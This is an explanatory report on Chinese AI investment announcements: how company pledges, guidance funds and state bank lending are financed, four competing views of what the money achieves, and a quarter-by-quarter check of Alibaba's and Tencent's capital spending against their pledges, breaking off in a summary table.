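# Chinese AI investment announcements and what they have delivered

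## How Chinese AI is financed and what an announcement commits

Chinese investment in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from large technology companies, venture capital, the stock market, state investment funds, and state-owned banks and telecom operators. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has promised more than $53 billion over three years, according to The Standard's *Alibaba weighs offshore bond sale next year, Bloomberg reports*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has discussed spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The central government set up the National AI fund, with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI companies, in January 2025, according to *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* by Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment.

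Each of these figures is an announced sum, the headline figure of a plan, pledge or fund before anyone has raised or spent the money. A realisation rate is the money later raised, invested or spent, divided by the announced sum. The rate can differ a good deal depending on which of the three amounts is used. A fund that raises half its target and invests half of what it raised has a rate of 50 percent for money raised and 25 percent for money invested.

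### Company profits and borrowing

Alibaba, Tencent (games and the WeChat messaging app), ByteDance and the search company Baidu fund AI first from the earnings of their other businesses, mainly shopping, games and advertising. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, attributes most of Chinese AI's growth to private technology firms and describes state support as an addition to the tens of billions of dollars those firms invest.

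Companies record much of this spending as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on lasting assets such as servers, chips and data centres. Capex also includes assets unrelated to AI. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capex. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

The three biggest spenders, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, have all recently turned to outside lenders or shareholders for money. ByteDance expected its 2025 profit of about $50 billion to cover much of its 2026 spending plan, but it also signed a $29.6 billion loan in September 2026, as Chuang reported in *ICBC, HSBC among major lenders on ByteDance's $30 billion financing*. Tencent sold bonds in June and returned to the market in October, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent draws strong demand for US$4.5 billion debt sale, defying AI scrutiny*. Alibaba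 launched a $10 billion share placement in August to pay for computing infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, and by November it was asking banks about a possible bond sale. It needs a quota from the state planning agency to issue those bonds, The Standard reported, so the state has some say even over private borrowing. Alibaba and Tencent had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, as City News Service reported in *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

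### Investors' money for the model developers

Companies that do little besides build models have no such profits. MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first three quarters of 2025 and lost $512 million. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of that year and lost 2.4 billion yuan. These figures come from *China's cash-hungry tech firms rush to tap Hong Kong markets*, a Business Times article on the two companies' stock-market listings in January 2026.

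Both companies sought more money within months. In July MiniMax sought HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) from shares and convertible bonds, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax seeks to raise total $16.04 billion via share sale*. The same month Zhipu offered HK$31.4 billion of shares at HK$1,588 each, as The Standard reported in *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise $68 billion*. In September Zhipu sought about $5 billion more from shares and convertible bonds, by which time the price per share was HK$714, according to *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance* in the state-run newspaper Global Times. In November City News Service reported that both companies' shares were at roughly a tenth of their former highs. A developer that depends on selling shares and convertible bonds can lose access to that funding much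 faster than Tencent can lose its games revenue.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, closed a $3.5 billion private round in July, Global Times reported. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised more than $7.4 billion, including about $3 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. A second round in October brought in about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), twice the original target. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the biggest investors, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*.

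### Why foreign venture money left

A decade ago, much of the venture money would have been American. According to Wang, deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 and roughly 20 percent in 2023. Tension between Washington and Beijing caused most of the fall. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum firms. The order took effect only in January 2025, but many international investors split off or shrank their Chinese businesses in anticipation. Private Chinese money could not fill the gap. Asset management rules issued in 2018 had cut off its largest domestic source. Beijing then campaigned against the big internet companies in 2021, while an American audit law threatened to expel Chinese firms from the New York exchanges where startups had hoped to list and their investors had hoped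 to cash out. By 2024 venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade, and state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of the new money paid into funds.

That 82 percent is a share of a much smaller total than before, and it describes venture funds in general. The leading model developers are financed differently. The National AI fund at one point planned to lead DeepSeek's June round but eventually invested about $150 million, Mint reported, or some 2 percent of the money. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, it was the only outside investor allowed to invest directly in the company and keep voting rights, while the others had to go through a partnership that Liang controls. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions were also among the October investors.

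### How a guidance fund works

Most state money for young companies passes through government guidance funds, which are public-private investment funds meant to both earn a return and serve industrial policy. *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how they work. A ministry, province or city creates the fund and sets a fundraising target. It commonly aims to supply 20 to 30 percent of the target from its own budget and raise the rest, which Chinese officials call social capital, from other investors. To attract them, the sponsor may give up its own interest payments or agree to absorb their losses. The limited partners supply the cash, and a general partner, which may be a state investment firm or a hired professional manager, picks the investments.

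The fund can buy stakes in companies directly or put its money into sub-funds, which raise further money. A 100 billion yuan national venture fund that Beijing launched in late 2025 has three tiers. The national company invests in regional funds, which invest in sub-funds that private venture firms typically run. Wang reports that its planners want it to mobilise a trillion yuan over its lifetime. If the national company supplied 30 percent of each regional fund, and the regional funds supplied 30 percent of each sub-fund, 100 billion yuan could become about 1.1 trillion, provided the regional funds and sub-funds each raised the other 70 percent elsewhere.

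"Social capital" is often state money, although the term suggests private investment. The best-known guidance fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which Beijing created in 2014 to build up the chip industry and has since renewed twice. In its first phase, the Ministry of Finance held about 26 percent, an arm of the China Development Bank 23 percent, the state tobacco company 14 percent, and the telecom operator China Mobile 7 percent. Luong and colleagues quote a Chinese commentator who found no private investors in that phase.

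Fund figures are hard to interpret for two more reasons. First, the state carved part of the National AI fund out of the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the two headline figures counts some money twice, as does adding a fund's figure to those of its sub-funds. Second, the money is less firmly committed than the funds' nominal terms of 15 to 20 years suggest, because many Chinese investments resemble loans. Wang found that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a clause requiring the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a listing date or another target.

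### State banks and telecom operators

State banks and telecom operators are involved in both state and company funding. They invest in guidance funds, as China Mobile did. The operators also build their own data centres, and the banks lend to private firms. Chuang reported that 15 Chinese banks supplied 64 percent of ByteDance's September loan, led by the state-controlled Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and Bank of China.

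ByteDance decides how to use that loan and has to repay it, and HSBC lent $1.5 billion as part of the same deal, so the loan shouldn't be counted as state investment in AI. A guidance fund's stake in a startup is different because public officials have a say in choosing the startup and public money covers part of any loss. Companies also receive outright subsidies, though these can be small for a single AI company. iDeepWise, for example, won a government-backed competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash and 20 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024) describes a larger scheme of 10 billion yuan over five years, spread across small firms in many industries.

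### What each kind of announcement commits

None of the usual announcements is a contract to spend. They differ in how soon someone can check them and in the consequences of falling short.

One-year guidance from a listed company is the firmest kind of investment announcement. Tencent promised to at least double its AI investment in 2026, to more than 36 billion yuan, and shareholders will be able to check this against the accounts within months of the year's end. The promise covers only AI investment, so total capex can't show whether Tencent kept it. Total capex was already 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, well above the 36 billion yuan threshold.

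A multi-year pledge gives a company more leeway. Alibaba pledged "at least" 380 billion yuan over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2025 that the company might exceed that if demand held, according to ServerNews' *Сословное право доступа*. The figure is therefore a minimum, but The Straits Times calls it a rolling target, and if the three years roll forward, there is no fixed date on which to judge it. Alibaba can also leave the heaviest spending to the end. Its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 is even looser.

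A guidance fund's registered target is an ambition, and most of the money has to come from parties who may not yet have agreed to contribute. Wang notes that the usual national total for guidance funds counts committed capital, which investors have promised, not paid-in capital, which they have handed over. Luong and colleagues found that some funds struggled to collect even from their own government backers.

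Press reports of internal plans do not commit a company to anything, because the company has not announced them. The reported figures can also change substantially, as ByteDance's have. In May 2026 its reported AI infrastructure budget for the year rose from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. A later report in The Straits Times gave 400 to 500 billion yuan, though part of the increase may be because this figure covers all capex. The same report described the numbers as preliminary and open to revision at least every quarter, and because ByteDance is unlisted, outsiders have no regular public accounts to check them against. Baidu does not have even a reported internal plan. Its 2026 figure of 40 billion yuan is an industry estimate from *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元*, a Taiwanese news report by 聯合新聞網.

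Government plans are the loosest financial commitments of all. According to RAND's summary, the Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. These are output targets with no budget attached, but they still lead to spending because provinces and investors treat them as instructions. Wang writes that after the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023, provincial and city governments issued their own robot plans and funds. One national plan can therefore lead to many local funding announcements.

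A completed loan or share sale is much firmer than any of these because the company already has the money, but it usually doesn't firmly commit the company to spending that money on AI. ByteDance's loan and Tencent's October bonds are both for "general corporate purposes".

### From an announcement to a better model

Six things have to happen before an announced sum leads to a better model. Someone has to raise the money, spend it, obtain chips and install them in working data centres. Developers then have to carry out training runs there, and one of those runs has to produce a model better than the last.

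The first two steps raise different questions for companies and for funds. A company with large profits can usually start spending at once, so the doubt is whether it will spend the amount it announced and how long its cash flow and credit will last. A fund has to find investors first and then projects worth backing, and Luong and colleagues report that much of the money guidance funds raise never reaches a project. The record of earlier state investment in chips and electric vehicles is relevant to the next step, which is whether the money a fund invests produces a worthwhile industry.

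At the third step, a company may have the money but be unable to buy what it planned to. Export controls, the American and allied rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, restrict supply at any price and make what remains more expensive. Alibaba blames them in part for higher component costs, The Standard reported, and rising memory prices account for some of the increase in ByteDance's budget. A company that announces more spending may therefore get no more compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Spending in a given quarter may also not match the compute received in it, since companies can pay ahead. Tencent's cash outflow in the third quarter of 2026, for example, included advance payments for computing power.

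Wang reports that many data centres from the boom that began in 2023 have sat idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. According to ServerNews, however, Wu told investors in November 2025 that Alibaba was fully using even its three-to-five-year-old processors and had begun to ration customers' access. Both accounts are probably right, since a cloud company builds for customers it already has, while many local projects were built in response to policy signals. Chips that are in use may also be running existing models for users rather than training new ones. RAND notes that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to ration computing power between the two.

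The last step is the hardest to tie to a sum of money. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this a significant waste of resources. The number of models is a poor measure of progress. A more useful one is the capability lag, the time between any developer in the world first reaching a level of performance and a Chinese developer reaching it. This lag shows how far China is from the frontier models, which are those at or near the best general capability of their date.

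Successful models also attract investment. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for models it had built without outside investors, and it received billions in investment more than a year later. Moonshot raised its $3.5 billion on the success of Kimi K3. A well-funded developer with strong models may therefore have raised the money because of those models, and funds it receives in the autumn of 2026 cannot explain anything it released that summer.

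## Four views of what the announcements are worth

People who study, fund or run Chinese AI companies disagree about the stage between an announcement and a better model at which the money loses its effect. Four views recur, though few people hold any of them in pure form. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has given the best statements of two of them.

### Discount the announcements

The case for ignoring most of an announced sum starts with the people who announce it. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, worked through hundreds of Chinese documents, most of them from 2014 to 2020. The complaints they collected from officials, auditors and fund managers add up to an argument:

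1. Officials gain by setting up a fund. One government researcher said that local governments see each new area of investment as a way to get more money from Beijing. A venture investor described some of them as keen to show off and to follow the current fad.
2. They lose little if it fails. A former senior official noted that state-owned investors like guidance funds because nobody blames them for losses they made while following policy.
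3. Officials therefore create more funds, with higher targets, than local budgets and local companies can support. One manager gave up running such funds after a contract for a 10 billion yuan fund fell through because the local government couldn't afford it. Many regions started AI funds although they had few AI companies to invest in.
4. Some managers then place the money badly. In places with few AI companies, some chose projects that barely met the fund's own rules.

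If all four premises hold, an outsider can infer little from a fund's target about how much money will reach a useful AI project. By early 2020 the funds had raised less than half of their combined targets.

Chinese financiers make a related complaint about AI startups. One venture capitalist told Wang that the market resembles a children's game in which players pass a flower around to a drumbeat, and whoever holds it when the drumming stops loses. Each investor hopes to pass an overvalued company to the next before the fundraising stops. The financiers point to valuations that have risen faster than revenues, and to roughly 80,000 AI companies that dissolved or deregistered in two years. That number may be less alarming than it sounds, because the failure rate also depends on how many companies existed.

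The two complaints are also in tension, because money that a fund never raises can't inflate valuations. Both can be true if capital is scarce in most places and excessive in a few, which fits the financiers' own description of investors crowding into a handful of subsectors.

Luong and colleagues say the funds "should not be casually dismissed". They found that some disciplined funds, often run by professional managers, did raise and invest large amounts. They also think even a flawed fund is very likely better than the cash handouts and direct state ownership China might otherwise use. Their evidence supports discounting state announcements, but by less for well-run funds. That evidence doesn't easily apply to companies. Alibaba had spent about 190 billion of its pledged 380 billion yuan by the end of June 2026, about 16 months after the pledge, as 李 reported in *阿里电话会：AI年化收入突破495亿*.

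If this view is right, new state funds will make no visible difference to Chinese models in 2027, and the strongest releases will come from developers that owe little to those funds. The clearest evidence against it would come from the National AI fund. If, by the end of 2027, the fund had invested most of its 60 billion yuan and developers it backed before they were famous were releasing frontier models, the discount would look much too large. The fund's stake in DeepSeek wouldn't count, because it invested long after DeepSeek had succeeded.

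### The waste is the price of a method that works

Wang accepts most of this evidence but draws a different conclusion. When Beijing names a priority, provincial funds, private investors and founders crowd into it, and far too many companies make nearly the same product. They cut prices, and most of them fail. The survivors emerge with low costs, short product cycles and a dense network of suppliers, and they sell abroad because the home market is full. Many investors lose their money, but Beijing cared more about building an industry than about returns.

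Short time horizons speed the process up. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results to show before their next review. Private investors also want their money back quickly, and about two-thirds of the buyback clauses in Chinese venture deals make the founder personally liable for repaying them. By the time a national fund's money reaches a company, the investors often want returns within three to five years.

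The precedent is electric vehicles. About 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 of them closed after subsidies began to shrink. In 2025 BYD, one of the survivors, overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. In AI, Wang points to a fall of more than 90 percent in the price of using Chinese models through their developers' interfaces. Foreign customers have since adopted the models. In February 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, Chinese models handled more text than American ones for the first time. A month later Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up about 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

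Beijing tolerates price wars even though its leaders complain about them. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the Politburo has begun a campaign against involution, the Chinese term for ever fiercer competition over shrinking returns. But cheap, plentiful products also spread AI through the economy, as Beijing wants, so many observers doubt that officials will enforce the campaign.

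The fall in prices is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, describes how the price war began. DeepSeek released its V2 model that May at 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product within days, and ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek with its flagship model. Neither DeepSeek nor ByteDance was a product of the state funds, since DeepSeek's money came from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and ByteDance had large profits of its own.

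Wang writes that parts of the AI industry would have advanced less without the funding. That may be true of humanoid robots, where provincial funds followed a ministry's guidelines. It is harder to show for language models, because private companies had their own reasons to rush to build them after ChatGPT.

Wang expects AI to follow electric vehicles into overcapacity and then exports, if Beijing keeps to the same approach. By 2027 that should mean fewer model developers in China, lower prices and more foreign users. Chinese models need not lead in capability for this to happen, since they can win customers on price. The argument would be weaker if many developers failed without leaving strong exporters, or if the surviving exporters had never depended on state money. A fall in exports after other countries closed their markets would not weaken it, because Wang considers restrictions on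 market access the measure most likely to work against Chinese AI companies. Wang thinks limits on their funding will change little.

### Chips are the limit, not money

"Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in the 2024 interview. He said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. If he was right, then beyond some point a bigger budget only makes companies bid more for the same chips.

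Liang's estimates implied a worse shortage than chip counts alone would suggest. He thought the best Chinese developers needed about twice the compute of the best foreign ones to reach the same result because their model designs and training were less efficient, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data, for a total of four times as much. On those rough figures for 2024, a Chinese developer with half as many chips as an American rival, of the same quality, would have had the equivalent of one-eighth of the rival's compute. DeepSeek was working to narrow these efficiency gaps.

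Liang was relaxed about money in 2024 because he owned a hedge fund. By the summer of 2026 DeepSeek was raising billions from outsiders, and chips were still the main worry. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting at which investors asked about training on Chinese chips more than anything else. Liang was cautiously optimistic about Huawei's chips, though he expected America to keep its lead in capability for now. He also said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek can still use its money to get around part of the ban.

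Analysts of export controls have been more moderate. RAND wrote in 2025 that the lack of advanced chips could significantly limit the growth of China's AI industry, and that even massive state support would struggle to end the shortage. Controls on chipmaking machines had already delayed China's mass production of AI chips by years. But RAND thought the controls were unlikely to halt China's progress, because companies were stockpiling and smuggling chips and building data centres abroad.

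In November 2026 Washington issued rules restricting the last of those escape routes, remote access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that week that the rules would probably slow the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. He told analysts that Tencent faced limits on both the computing power it rents and what it builds itself, according to *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*, published by the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Tencent's capex had just jumped from 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter to 81.4 billion in the third. Tencent is a strong example for this view because it spent far more and still expected its next model later, although executives also have an obvious reason to blame Washington when a model is late.

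A day later, on Alibaba's results call, chief executive Eddie Wu said that 2027 and 2028 might be the tightest years for computing power in China, and that Alibaba might lower both its 20-gigawatt target and its capital spending. The Hong Kong news outlet HK01 reported his remarks in *阿里巴巴業績會*. Cash flow, as well as chips, may be a reason for such a cut. Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan in that quarter, and Wu expected cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028.

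The best evidence on the other side comes from the same call. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Wu said, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Alibaba has announced that it is already training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its design subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. Wu expects Alibaba to do most of its training on T-Head's chips in 2027 and 2028, HK01 reported. Alibaba sells computing power on those chips, so he has an interest in praising them. His two messages are consistent if Chinese chip output is growing quickly from a level far below demand.

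If chips are the limit, Chinese models in 2027 should improve only as fast as chip supply and training efficiency allow, regardless of budgets. With the November rules in force, the capability lag should stay the same or grow, and some releases should be delayed. The new Qwen will be an early test. If it came within a few months of the frontier after training entirely on Alibaba's own chips, this view would have difficulty explaining the result. If the lag shrank throughout 2027 under unchanged controls, supporters of the view would probably have to abandon it.

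### Private competition and efficient methods drive progress

RAND, which credits private companies with most of the growth, comes close to this position. It calls parts of the state's policy wasteful, including how officials allocate AI chips to companies. But it thinks state support for research, talent, subsidised compute and applications will speed up progress. It forecasts that China will remain "at least a close second place" behind the United States.

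Liang put a purer version of this view in 2024: "More investments do not equal more innovation." If they did, he said, the big companies would already have monopolised innovation. He said China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He argues that better methods let a developer do more with the same chips, and that such methods come from small groups free to try things. Competitors then copy whatever works. A ministry that announces a fund doesn't supply the ideas or the groups, so its announcement should explain little of what follows.

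DeepSeek's V2 is the standard example. Its researchers redesigned attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to the words before it, so that it needed only 5 to 13 percent of the usual memory. The idea began with one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months making it work. The new attention mechanism, together with a design that reduced computation, brought the cost of running the model to about one-seventh that of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and one-seventieth that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek still tries to leave its researchers about half their working time for their own projects.

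Other developers now report gains of this kind. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in November 2026 with the same base model as before, and attributed the improvement mainly to post-training, the training that follows a model's long initial run. Zhipu reported a 50 percent gain in coding over the previous version by its own figures, according to Global Times. Lau warned of delays but said that Tencent's computing efficiency was rising quickly every year.

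DeepSeek is a less clear-cut example than its admirers suggest. Its researchers were clever, but they also had unusually good hardware. According to ChinaTalk, High-Flyer had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which no other Chinese company outside the technology giants could match. The researchers were also mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from top universities, and RAND credits the state with supporting talent.

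Another problem is that competitors can copy efficient methods. DeepSeek publishes its research and releases its models openly, so an American developer with more chips can adopt the same ideas. Efficient methods can explain why Chinese models keep improving, but not why the lag should shrink, unless Chinese developers find such methods faster than others copy them.

Without a definition of "close", RAND's forecast of a close second place would fit almost any outcome in 2027. A more testable expectation is that the best Chinese models will come from private developers, that the ranking of those developers won't match the size of their budgets, and that little will change after a big state announcement. Strong evidence against this would be a ranking of Chinese models that closely follows the compute each developer has, or a developer built with state money from the start that overtakes the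 private ones.

### Which views can be true together

The complaints about guidance funds and the complaints about chips can both be right, because the first concern public money and the second come mostly from companies that already have money. A city can fail to raise money for its AI fund in the same month that Tencent fails to get enough chips. Scarce chips and efficient methods are also compatible. Liang said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources. Wang and Liang agree that a lack of funding isn't what holds Chinese AI back, but Liang thinks a shortage of chips does, while Wang thinks foreign demand matters more.

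The sceptics and Wang disagree about what remains after the waste. The answer depends on whether the successful companies needed the state's money. The number of failed companies won't settle it, since both sides expect a great many failures.

Wang's electric-vehicle precedent also fits poorly with a chip shortage that limits AI development. Chinese carmakers could quickly turn more capital into more cars because no comparable ban kept them from buying what they needed, but more capital can't quickly produce a larger supply of advanced chips. If that difference is decisive, heavy investment in AI will mostly raise the price of compute until Chinese chipmakers can produce more.

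These disagreements turn on five factual questions:

1. Do companies spend what they announce, and can they keep it up? If they fall short because they lack the cash or never meant to spend it, the sceptics' discount should cover companies too. If they can't get chips, Liang's complaint explains the shortfall better.
2. Do state funds raise and invest what they announce? The sceptics' evidence is strongest here, but most of it dates from before the current AI boom.
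3. What has earlier state investment produced in AI, chips and electric vehicles? Wang needs successful companies that would have been weaker or absent without the state's money.
4. How much computing power can the money buy? If Chinese chips are becoming good and plentiful enough for training, a larger budget will soon matter more than it does now.
5. Has model capability followed the spending? If the lag has moved with neither state funds nor company budgets, efficient methods become the likelier explanation for China's progress.

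## Do the companies spend what they announce, and can they keep it up?

Most of the evidence for discounting Chinese announcements comes from public funds. Whether to discount company announcements too depends on the companies' own record, and their oldest pledges large enough to test date from spring 2020.

### The pledges of 2020

In April 2020 Alibaba's cloud division said it would invest 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) over three years. That was about half of the whole company's revenue in its 2019 financial year, according to *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud* (Huang, 2020). Tencent followed in May with 500 billion yuan ($70 billion) over five years. *Tencent to Invest $70 Billion in 'New Infrastructure'* (Ding, 2020) describes this as a response to a government call for investment in "new infrastructure", a loose term for anything that supports science and technology projects.

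Reports from the time differ on what Alibaba's money was for. Huang mentions infrastructure such as data centres, which would appear in the accounts as capex. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud announces mammoth infrastructure investment* (2020) describes research and development on operating systems, servers, chips and networks, and much of that would be salaries. Zhang, in *Alibaba Cloud to invest extra 200 billion yuan in next three years*, calls the sum additional, so it may have been on top of existing plans. Alibaba Cloud repeated the figure in July, in a statement carried by ANSA (2020), and spoke of expanding both its infrastructure and its products.

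Tencent's list was longer. Dowson Tong, the head of its cloud business, said the money would go mainly to cloud computing, AI, blockchain, supercomputing, quantum computing and data centres, and he also mentioned innovation centres and industrial parks, Xinhua reported. South China Morning Post's *Tencent to invest US$70 billion in new digital infrastructure* adds 5G networks. Politics may explain the breadth, since a company responding to a government slogan has good reason to announce a large figure and count many kinds of spending towards it. The slogan "new infrastructure" had just appeared in the government's annual work report for the first time. Tong said in an interview published by 光明日報, *騰訊宣佈五年5000億投入計劃,發力新基建*, that this had greatly encouraged Tencent, which hoped to play a deeper part in national strategy.

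Capex gives a partial check on both pledges. Subtracting Alibaba's free cash flow from its cash from operations gives an estimate of its capex. In the four recent quarters for which a reported capex figure is available, the estimate is within about 2 percent of it. For the year to March 2024, the first full year after the pledge ran out, the estimate is about 26 billion yuan for the entire company. Keeping the pledge through capex alone would have taken 67 billion yuan a year. Either Alibaba cut its capex by more than half as soon as the three years ended, or it never spent at the pledged rate on servers and data centres.

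The second explanation is more likely. In February 2025 Alibaba said that its new 380 billion yuan plan would exceed its total spending on AI and cloud over the past decade (Fortune, 2025). By the same estimate, roughly 100 billion of that spending came in the last two years of the decade. That leaves less than about 300 billion for the previous eight years, and meeting the 2020 pledge would have required spending 200 billion of it in three years.

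To spend 500 billion yuan over five years, Tencent had to average 100 billion a year. Its capex was about 17 billion in the third quarter of 2024, calculated from the 24 percent fall that Tencent (2025) reported a year later, and 79.2 billion in all of 2025. That 2025 total was about a fifth below the required average, even during an AI boom, so Tencent's capex over the five years almost certainly fell well short of 500 billion.

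None of this proves that either company broke its word, because research spending doesn't appear in capex, and a target that also covers industrial parks and quantum computing is very easy to meet. But anyone who read the two announcements as forecasts of data-centre spending would have greatly overestimated it.

### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan

The pledge of February 2025 is easier to check. Alibaba gave no breakdown, but it said the money was for AI and cloud infrastructure, and most infrastructure spending is capex. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives capex for the June quarters of 2025 and 2026, and 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) gives it for the September quarters. The December 2025 and March 2026 quarters together account for the remaining 56 billion yuan of the year's total of 126 billion. The table splits that amount using the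 cash-flow method.

| Quarter ending | Alibaba's capex (billion yuan) | Free cash flow (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 | −18.8 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | −21.8 |
| December 2025 | about 29 | 11.3 |
| March 2026 | about 27 | −17.3 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | −44.7 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 |

Capex over these six quarters adds up to about 244 billion yuan, or 64 percent of the announced sum, with just over half of the three years gone. Nearly all of it seems to count towards the pledge, since 李 put progress at about 190 billion after five quarters, when capex totalled 194 billion. At the average pace of the last two quarters, Alibaba would reach 380 billion in the spring of 2027, about ten months early. At half that pace, it would still get there before the end of 2027.

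One reason for this good record is that the pledge was modest. It averages 127 billion yuan a year, only slightly more than the 120 billion or so that Alibaba put into AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025, the first of which ended before the pledge.

Alibaba's capex fell for three quarters in a row through March 2026, then more than doubled in the June quarter, as KrASIA's *Alibaba’s cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill* noted. Weak demand does not explain the decline, since Eddie Wu said in November 2025 that the company's servers were "seriously lagging" behind customers' orders, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. Alibaba attributes the June jump partly to fluctuations in its purchasing cycle, so a single quarter's spending is weak evidence of its intentions. It also cites higher prices for a broad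 range of chip components, so some of the extra money bought no extra equipment.

Wu has changed his mind about the total more than once. In November 2025 he said that 380 billion now seemed a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. By August 2026 he intended to go well beyond it, Mint reported. In November 2026 he warned of a possible cut, but also forecast that spending would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. A cut is therefore more likely to affect the extra spending he had hinted at and the 20-gigawatt target than the original 380 billion.

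### Tencent's jump

In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent's capex was only 13 billion yuan. It could easily have paid for more, with free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan that quarter and net cash (cash minus debt) of 102.4 billion. Tencent said at the time that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, according to a Business Times article from a year later, *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

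Tencent promised to invest more than 36 billion yuan in AI in 2026. Its capex was about 32 billion in the first quarter, 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third. The nine-month total of 166 billion is more than double its capex for all of 2025, an increase of 87 billion. Capex includes more than AI, but at least 36 billion of this year's total has probably gone to AI.

The sceptics' discount would have been wrong here, because even the full 36 billion was far too low a guide to Tencent's capex. Tencent was probably cautious because it didn't know how many chips it could get. A promise made during a shortage may reflect expected supply more than how much the company wants to spend.

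Tencent expects capex to stay near its current peak in the fourth quarter and through 2027, and to ease gradually from 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. If "near its peak" means about 81 billion yuan a quarter, Tencent will spend roughly 247 billion in 2026 and 326 billion in 2027, about four times its 2025 capex.

### ByteDance and Baidu

ByteDance's first reported plan for 2026, discussed in late 2025, was to spend 160 billion yuan on AI alone. Its total capex in 2025 was about $25 billion, according to The Straits Times. That is somewhat more than 160 billion yuan, so the first plan may have meant little growth. In May 2026, ByteDance raised the plan to more than 200 billion yuan and moved a larger share of it to Chinese chips, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026).

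The later reports of 400 to 500 billion yuan for 2026 also included a figure of roughly $100 billion for 2027, if economic and business conditions are favourable. That would be four times what ByteDance spent in 2025. ByteDance publishes no accounts, so none of these figures can be given a realisation rate. Journalists may later report what it spent in 2026, as they did for 2025, but their sources could define capex differently from the people who described the plan. Each new report has given a higher figure than the last, and the reports are better evidence of the direction of spending than of the amount.

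The outside estimate of Baidu's 2026 spending is 40 billion yuan, about half of what Tencent spent in one quarter. Baidu's chief is also more cautious than Wu. He warned of an AI "bubble" in November 2026, according to The Standard.

### Announced sums against spending

| Announcement | Announced sum | Spending to set against it | Realisation rate (money spent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 2020 | 200 billion yuan over three years | About 26 billion of capex in the year after it ended; 67 billion a year needed | Probably below 100 percent on capex alone |
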